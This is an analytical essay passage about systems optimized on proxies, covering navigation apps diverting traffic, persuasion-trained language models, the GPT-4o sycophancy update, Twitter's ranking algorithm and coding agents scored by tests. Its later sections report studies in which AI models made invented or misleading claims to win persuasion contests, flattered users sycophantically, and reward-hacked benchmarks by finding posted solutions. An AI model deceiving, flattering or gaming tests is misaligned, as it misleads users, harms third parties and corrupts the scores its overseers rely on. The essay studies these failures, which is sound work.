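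In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Google researchers Arora, Cabannes and colleagues simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users save an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. For users the app diverts from their usual route, the savings are 12.5% and 3.4%. The traffic data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings as congestion returned. These averages cover only the app's users, so they don't measure the effects on people living along the new routes.

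### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a borough a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into Manhattan. Drivers had cut through it for decades to avoid the queue for the bridge, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), but the borough's police chief said that apps had begun steering thousands of cars a day into town. The mayor, Judah Zeigler, told the radio programme *Here & Now* that the borough had been working with Waze and Google for a while, and that restricting the streets was the only way to remove them from the apps' algorithms (BTPM, 2018).

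On 22 January 2018 Leonia closed about 60 streets to outsiders during rush hours. Courthouse News reports that more than 70 streets were closed, from 6 to 10 in the morning and 4 to 9 in the evening, seven days a week. People who lived or worked in Leonia could get a yellow tag for their cars. Other drivers risked a $200 fine unless they had a destination in town.

The streets became much quieter, and one resident told CBS News that it felt "like home again" (*N.J. Towns Ordered To End Ban On Out-Of-Town Drivers*). According to News 12 New Jersey, the borough's attorney later said that the borough had never enforced the ban, so the signs and the apps' treatment of the streets as closed were apparently enough to reduce traffic. The ban also caused problems inside the borough. Brazeal (2018), in *Roads for Residents Only*, mentions shops that lost customers and residents who had trouble hosting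 visitors.

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia to get home, sued within days, and the state's Department of Transportation joined the case in June. In August, Judge Peter Bariso struck down the ordinances in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* because they affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had not obtained the department's approval (Bariso, 2018).

Leonia passed revised ordinances that September. The state's transportation commissioner rejected them as invalid on their face, citing a 1955 attorney general's opinion. In 2020, appeal judges in the Superior Court of New Jersey sent the matter back because the law required the commissioner to examine the borough's evidence (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*). The commissioner did so and rejected the ordinances again. The court upheld that decision in April 2022 (*In re Borough of Leonia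 Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*).

### Whether the closures moved the traffic

Drivers who could no longer cut through Leonia still had to reach the bridge. CBS News reported Bariso's view that the closures had clogged the state roads leading to it. His view is plausible, but he ruled before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and he relied on a state engineer's statement that Leonia had put up signs on streets next to Grand Avenue, rather than on traffic measurements. Leonia objected that a traffic study might have shown no effect on the state road.

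Closures can also spread from town to town, much as erosion past the groins at Westhampton Beach led to more groins. In 2018 Weehawken, another New Jersey town, was also banning outside traffic at certain hours, though it may have had its own reasons. New Jersey law requires a town to notify its neighbours before it adopts a traffic rule that affects their roads, and Leonia did so for its revised ordinances. The requirement applies to towns and counties, but not to companies that change a routing algorithm.

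Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggested in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018) that Leonia could instead narrow its streets or make them one-way, so that driving through took longer than waiting for the bridge. This could work without the app companies' cooperation, because their apps measure travel time. City Monitor reports that residents elsewhere in the United States took advantage of this by sending Waze false reports of accidents on their streets. Narrow streets also slow residents down, and the diverted cars again have to go somewhere else.

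### How much of the traffic comes from the apps

Zeigler attributed 8,000 extra vehicles on Leonia's side streets to the apps. That is the most specific figure for the town, but Zeigler was the official defending the closures. The state's traffic counts suggested otherwise. The commissioner accepted that Leonia had complicated traffic at peak hours but concluded that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge did not explain it. The appeal judges agreed, although they only had to decide whether the commissioner had reasonable grounds. Leonia's case relied on a 1998 traffic report, which suggests that its traffic problem predates smartphones.

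The link to apps is more direct in the Gotthard valley in Switzerland, where long queues form on the motorway before a tunnel through the Alps. Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas (2026) report in *Who Breathes the Detour?* that navigation systems then send drivers along the smaller road through the villages, where they block buses and emergency vehicles. More than 3,000 people signed a petition for protection, and the canton has since closed some motorway ramps to keep traffic on the motorway.

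Zeiter and colleagues simulated the air breathed in six villages. In one, rerouting lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust pollutant. This result comes from a single simulation run and may not hold up, but it suggests that a detour does not necessarily harm everyone along it, since cars idling in a queue on a nearby motorway pollute a village too.

Apps appear to send drivers through particular towns when a main road jams. There is no reliable figure for how much of the traffic on residential streets they account for in general, and simulations give conflicting results on whether they increase or reduce it. Finding out would require counting cars on those streets on days with and without the apps' detours. Google could do this, since it has already varied its routing from day to day for another purpose.

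### Routing that counts other people's time

In the two-road example, the total is lowest when 160 drivers divert. An app could stop there if it added to each route's travel time the delay that one more car would cause everyone else. With 160 diverted, the adjusted times are equal, at 13.6 + 8.1 = 21.7 minutes for the side street and 19.6 + 2.1 = 21.7 minutes for the highway, so the app would stop diverting drivers.

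The difficulty is that the app would recommend a 19.6-minute trip to someone who could make it in 13.6. Cornacchia and colleagues think that providers can't reach the best pattern for the whole system because they can't make drivers comply. They may not need to, since Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that giving moderate weight to other people's time was enough to save a significant amount of travel time overall.

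Google has tested a mild version on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten US cities. In each city, Google chose roughly 100 road segments that were often congested. On some days its app added a penalty to routes that used them, so that trips with a similarly fast alternative avoided them, and on other days it routed as normal. Fewer than 2% of trips changed. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5–1%. Across all affected roads, including those that took the extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

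This is better evidence than any of the simulations, and people who don't use the app also benefited. But it compares two ways of routing, so it can't show how streets with apps differ from streets without them. The reported results cover speed, travel time and fuel, but not noise or accidents. In Atlanta, the change moved cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which got slightly more traffic. The app favoured alternatives of a similar road type, which should have kept most of those cars off residential streets, though Arora and Kreidieh give no figures for such streets. They also write that system-wide routing is "not yet present" in the leading navigation products.

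The app would need a separate term for noise and danger. Suppose that in the two-road example, the harm each diverted car does to people living on the side street is equivalent to two minutes of lost time. The best number of cars to divert then falls from 160 to 120. If the harm is equivalent to eight minutes or more, the app should divert nobody. Somebody would have to set this value, and residents and drivers would presumably choose different ones.

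Adding drivers' pollution exposure to a navigation app's objective could make matters worse for residents. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) tests routes through New York City that reduce the pollution a driver breathes, and proposes building them into navigation tools. These routes rely less on highways than the fastest routes do and more on local streets, where the air is cleaner. Drivers who took them would emit exhaust near the people who live on those streets.

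## Language models trained to win approval, sales and votes

A navigation app chooses routes to reduce travel time. Developers can also score a system by how people respond to it, and adjust it until it gets the response they want more often. The response might be a purchase, a vote, a reply or a click on a thumbs-up button. Developers do this with language models, which write a chatbot's answers, and with the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed.

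A thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes from one person at one moment, and the measured region ends there. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot says the friend was entirely to blame, and the user clicks thumbs-up. If the user regrets losing the friend a year later, the harm has been displaced over time, because it falls on the same person after the rating is recorded. The friend never gets an apology, which is displacement onto another person. If the chatbot misunderstands the question and the user clicks thumbs-down, that is an ordinary failure, because the rating reflects it.

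### Messages written for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

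El and Zou used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to simulate an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two messages, and each character commented on them and chose one. In one method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that most characters chose. In the other, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

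They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material. Two equally persuasive models would each win half the choices, so the table shows the trained model's gain in percentage points above 50. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to flag harmful messages, and the last two columns show the share flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Task | Model | Gain in choices won | Misleading claims or added figures | Populist language or unsafe encouragement |
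|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | not checked |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% | not checked |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% (populist) |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% (populist) |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% (unsafe) |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% (unsafe) |

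The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning, which gave Llama the 6.3-point gain in sales, raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The election figures come from different models, with Llama gaining 4.9% in votes and Qwen showing the 22.3% rise in disinformation. The social media figures both describe the same trained Qwen model, which gained 7.5 points while disinformation rose by 188.6%, although it still appeared in fewer than one post in twenty. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training than before.

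The automated checks were crude. The disinformation check only tested whether a message contained numbers that were not in the source, so it would flag a true figure that the source lacked and miss a false statement that contained no numbers. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people". El and Zou labelled 20 messages per check by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages they judged to encourage unsafe behaviour. Its results also varied between runs, flagging 1.8% of the original Llama model's sales pitches in one run and 2.5% in each of the other two. That 0.7-point spread is larger than the 0.3-point increase after training.

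El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat the original models in every task. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. But disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. There is therefore better evidence that training for votes produces populist speeches than that it produces false ones.

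Real people responded much as the simulated shoppers did. El and Zou asked 38 people to choose between pitches from the original and trained Llama models, and the trained model won 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). But the pitches covered only 49 products. At the rate in the table, one or two pitches would have been misleading, too few to show how people respond to deception.

None of the simulated shoppers received a product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer might discover the truth when the case arrived, which would be displacement over time. An honest competitor would also have lost a sale. A false campaign speech could affect everyone the winner governs, including people who never read it. The study measured content that could cause such harm, but not the harm. The original models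 also made false claims, so only the increase after training can count as displaced harm.

Nobody appears to have replicated the study directly, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a similar effect in a different setting. They used trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another, the juror, to convict on a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's estimated probability of conviction rose.

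Before training, the smaller of the two main models moved a sceptical juror from 10% to an average of 59%. After 100 training steps, it moved the juror to 96%, and its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a real court, the person harmed would be the accused, who neither makes the argument nor gives the response that earns the reward.

Training of this kind does not always have a clear effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of training under business incentives raised the rate of deception by only two points, which was not statistically significant.

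### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

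OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not describe a test that removed only the ratings signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

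Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. If a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, a stranger rating the advice would have less reason than the user to prefer an answer that blames the friend.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this impression. It gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

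Users disliked some of GPT‑4o's flattery and reported it, which helped OpenAI notice the problem. But OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes a failure that ratings would miss. It says that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is displacement over time, in which harm appears after the feedback is collected, although OpenAI gave no figures for users who acted on bad advice and regretted it.

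OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This measures satisfaction over a longer period, but still only the user's. A user who never apologizes to a friend may be satisfied with that for years, so the measure would miss any harm to the friend.

OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It later wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

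*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm to other people. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The experiments measured willingness, so they don't show how often people failed to apologize.

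Whether training for approval causes sycophancy is less clear, partly because researchers use the word for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for dropping a correct answer under pressure, repeating the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models with only initial training on large amounts of text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. Further training starts with imitating example answers, before anyone optimizes the model for people's preferences, so this behaviour may not require a reward for approval.

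*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a different explanation, that models revise their answers in response to anything they read and give the user's claims too much weight. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models agreed with the source more often. If this explanation is right, the GPT-4o ratings may have strengthened an existing tendency. Making models resist users' mistakes might also make them less responsive to users' corrections.

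### Audits of Twitter's ranking

The program that orders posts on Twitter, now called X, doesn't write anything, but it is also optimized for people's responses. In April 2023 it used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. It resembles the recommendation service in the mathematical model, whose proxy counted engagement and left out well-being.

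Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's algorithm from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed as a baseline. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

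| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all topics) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political) | −0.18 |

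Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet on reflection, participants wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The engagement score doesn't measure this harm to the user. The algorithm also harmed people on the other political side, because readers thought worse of them. By contrast, if the algorithm shows a tweet that the reader scrolls past, it has made an ordinary error that the score can register.

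The audit measured people's reactions right after they read each tweet, and other evidence suggests the effect on their feelings towards political opponents may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm had no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other party.

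People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more, and their positions on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. One likely reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after switching it off. Whether a political shift is a harm depends on one's politics, but it is a lasting change that the engagement score doesn't measure. A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm may have influenced whom people follow.

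Milli and colleagues also tried a different objective, reordering each reader's 20 or so tweets by whether the reader wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, so the change spared readers some unpleasantness but did not protect the people the hostile tweets were about.

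A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This is promising, but a platform would choose from thousands of posts, while this variant chose from only 20, about half of which the algorithm had already picked.

### Whether the harm itself wins approval

A jetty blocks sand as a by-product of keeping a channel open, whereas a groin protects a beach by trapping sand. A system trained on people's responses could resemble either structure. Its accuracy might decline because the score doesn't reward accuracy, in which case developers could restore it without losing approval. Or people might be responding to the flattery or false claims, in which case removing them would lower the score. Both are displaced harm, but a company has more reason to leave the harm in place if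 removing it would reduce sales.

Sycophancy looks more like the groin. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the new version. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the research by Cheng and colleagues, reports that when AI validated harmful actions, people trusted it more and were less willing to repair conflicts. A developer who removed the validation might lose some of that trust.

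Anger on social media may win engagement in the same way. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what 715 X users said they valued with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that conflicted with their values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a post can do well because it provokes people to argue. Replies were rare in the data, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

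Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared. This suggests that a platform could remove some of the harm without losing likes and shares, though the result does not cover replies.

In El and Zou's sales task, misleading claims can't explain most of the gain in sales. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading rose by 0.3 percentage points, while the share of choices Llama won rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, but it gained almost no sales. Here the false claims look more like a by-product of a livelier style, or partly noise in the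 checks.

Lying more does not necessarily lead to winning more often. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had AI agents compete in bidding. Strong models that answered without a separate reasoning stage won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they lied more but won 66% of the time.

Wei and colleagues tested the question most directly, using 8,800 simulated trials. Misrepresentation, coercive language and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with persuading the juror, as were some honest strategies, such as logical argument. These are correlations, though the researchers adjusted for the strength of each case, the model and the instructions.

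They then subtracted a penalty from the reward for each dishonest or coercive strategy. This cut their use by more than half, but the models became much less persuasive than those trained without penalties. Results improved when they first trained the models on honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The larger model then used 60% fewer of the penalized strategies and still shifted the juror's belief 49% further than before training, whereas training without penalties had more than doubled the shift. The model could therefore achieve some of the persuasive gain honestly, but the rest came from strategies that harmed the accused.

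## Coding agents judged by tests, and the people who maintain the code

A coding agent is a language model that can read and change a project's files and run programs. Its developers can score its work without asking for anyone's approval, because a computer can run tests on the code. During training, the agent attempts a task, a program tests the result, and the agent becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that pass. Developers also use tests to compare finished agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

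A test runs code and compares the output with the right answer. One task from stdlib-js, a library of JavaScript functions, was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting any emoji made up of several characters. Its human author had written 26 tests. In one, the input is three emoji, a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the function passes if it returns only the pizza.

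The measured region is therefore the behaviour that the tests check. It leaves out whether other programmers can read the code, whether the documentation explains it, whether it has a security flaw that no test covers, and how hard it will be to change next year. It also leaves out the time people spend reviewing it. In open-source projects, where anyone can use the code and propose changes, these reviewers are called maintainers. They decide which changes to merge into the project, and many are volunteers.

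### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test scores with human judgement. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The tasks had taken human programmers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the tests.

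The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a project could merge without changes.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
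| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task. Starting from such a solution would save time for a maintainer who would otherwise have written the code, though the estimate is rough and METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

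Apart from the main function, the problems were about as common in the solutions that passed as in those that failed. This doesn't suggest that the agent passed tests by sacrificing documentation or readability, though four solutions are too few to be sure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, unmeasured qualities suffer because they compete with measured ones for a limited resource. Here, training on tests may simply have done little to improve the unmeasured qualities.

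For its next study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

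Some of the rejected changes did not properly fix the problem, and others had poor style. Still others fixed the problem but broke something elsewhere in the project, which is most like a groin's effect on the next beach. With newer Anthropic models, more of the rejections were for style alone.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. But each round of comments takes more of a maintainer's time, which the test score also leaves out.

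### Results for current models

These models and the benchmark are now old. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* provides more recent figures, from 100 tasks in 12 open-source projects. A solution has to pass the tests, then quality checks that cover unnecessary length, whether it follows the project's conventions, and how it compares with an expert's solution. Two AI models judge quality, with thresholds calibrated against human reviewers.

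| Model | Passed the tests | Passed the tests and the quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% |

Even for Opus 5.5, the best model on the list, more than a third of the solutions that passed the tests failed on quality. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 on the tests but gained 12 points on the combined measure. Opus 5 then gained 18 points on the tests but only four on the combined measure. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of this, but a rising test score is evidently a poor guide to whether the code is getting easier to maintain.

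Coding agents have little left to gain on some tests. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 attempts at tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Ruby on Rails (2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which Opus 5's changes were 1.65 times as long as the median for the task, and somebody has to read the extra lines. Habits like this did not predict whether a model solved a task, so the extra length looks like a by-product that developers could reduce without lowering the score.

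*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that works today but can make work for somebody later. More than 20 maintainers helped build the FrontierCode benchmark, which includes criteria for whether they would merge a change. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output, where the function also sent its text.

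The user sees the same warning either way. But if a maintainer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. A test that checks only today's output can't detect this, and the person who has to track down the missing lines may never have dealt with the agent. The maintainers of FrontierCode's tasks made correct use of the function a condition of passing, so their evaluation covers this particular future harm.

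### Cheating and incomplete tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In several of METR's 2025 runs, for example, the agent found the human programmer's finished solution online. METR excluded these runs and checked that the agent had not cheated in the others. Reward hacking therefore does not explain the gap METR found between code that passes the tests and code that could be merged.

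*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a similar policy. The first version of the Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard left out 12 of the 100 tasks because at least one of the top models had cheated on them successfully. Snorkel AI now runs each model three times and excludes the attempts that cheated, so it has to leave out only five tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version of FrontierCode gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

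Cheating and missing documentation need different remedies. When an agent cheats, its score is wrong even for what it is supposed to measure, so developers need to detect the cheating and discard the result. If an agent passes the tests honestly but leaves out the documentation, its score is correct, and detecting cheating won't help. Developers have to include documentation in the score or get somebody to review it.

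Detection has its own limit, since penalizing only the misconduct that developers observe can leave unobserved misconduct in place.

Adding more tests can also cause the opposite error. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was uncommon in METR's 2026 study. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

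### The cost of checking

An unmergeable solution on a benchmark does maintainers no harm, and METR paid the ones who took part in its study. The harm comes when somebody sends such code to a real project. Fable 5.1's 63 attempts at the Rails tasks cost $75 in total, or about $1.20 each, and took a median of 5.4 minutes. A maintainer may need longer than that just to understand the result. The agent may still have saved time overall if the project wanted the change, but otherwise the maintainer has lost part of an evening.

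Reports of security flaws create the same imbalance and are much better documented. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. It adds that maintainers used to get mostly worthless reports from language models and now get high-quality ones.

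Maintainers still have to check each report. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 he received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. After hours of checking, only one of the five remained, and its severity was low.

By November, curl had received another 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still awaiting assessment.

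On 26 October, curl changed its rules because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Cornelißen writes that the project now accepts reports of low and medium severity only as public posts. People who find such flaws without AI can no longer report them privately either.

### Flaws found faster than projects fix them

Most of Anthropic's reports come from Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report.

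| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure for repairs. It counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, and Poireault puts the number reported but not marked fixed at 4,866, which makes the repair rate about 4%. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls the result damning.

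The 629 is probably the better measure of repairs because it counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The 217 depends on how the ledger labels each entry. Based on the 629, the repair rate is 12%.

That is an improvement. On 22 May, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. But the number waiting for a patch went up as well. The calculation has the same form as a sediment budget:

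change in backlog = flaws reported − flaws patched

Between May and November, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched another 532, so the backlog grew from 1,499 to 4,458. It roughly tripled while the percentage of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, so anyone watching only the percentage would have thought the situation was improving.

The backlog overstates the number of real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals leave out many duplicates that earlier totals included, so the comparison with May is approximate. Patches always lag behind reports, so some of the recently reported flaws will presumably be fixed.

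Anthropic also publishes a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. Even if accurate, the rate can be a poor measure of how useful a report is to the person who receives it. It counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because, for example, it affects code that nobody can normally reach. In those cases the maintainer has to read the report but gains little from it. The rate also covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

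In October, Anthropic introduced a way around human review, the slowest step in its process. Projects that sign up for its OSS Scanner receive reports straight from the models. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that this solves Anthropic's problem by passing the checking to maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. The important difference from a groin is that the maintainers choose to take part. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that reports already overwhelm many projects, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

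### Whether finding a flaw does any harm

Most of these flaws were written by human programmers, often years ago, and none by Anthropic's models. An attacker could have found them without Anthropic's help, so the right baseline is a world in which the same flaws exist and nobody has told the maintainers. One flaw on Anthropic's list let an outsider bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain an administrator's powers. The project and its users are plainly better off now that the maintainers know about it.

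On that baseline, the work of sorting real reports from false ones is displaced harm, unlike the flaws themselves, at least where the maintainers did not ask for that work, because the number of findings goes up whether or not anyone has time to deal with them. The delay can also endanger users if a serious flaw is queued behind 19 false alarms.

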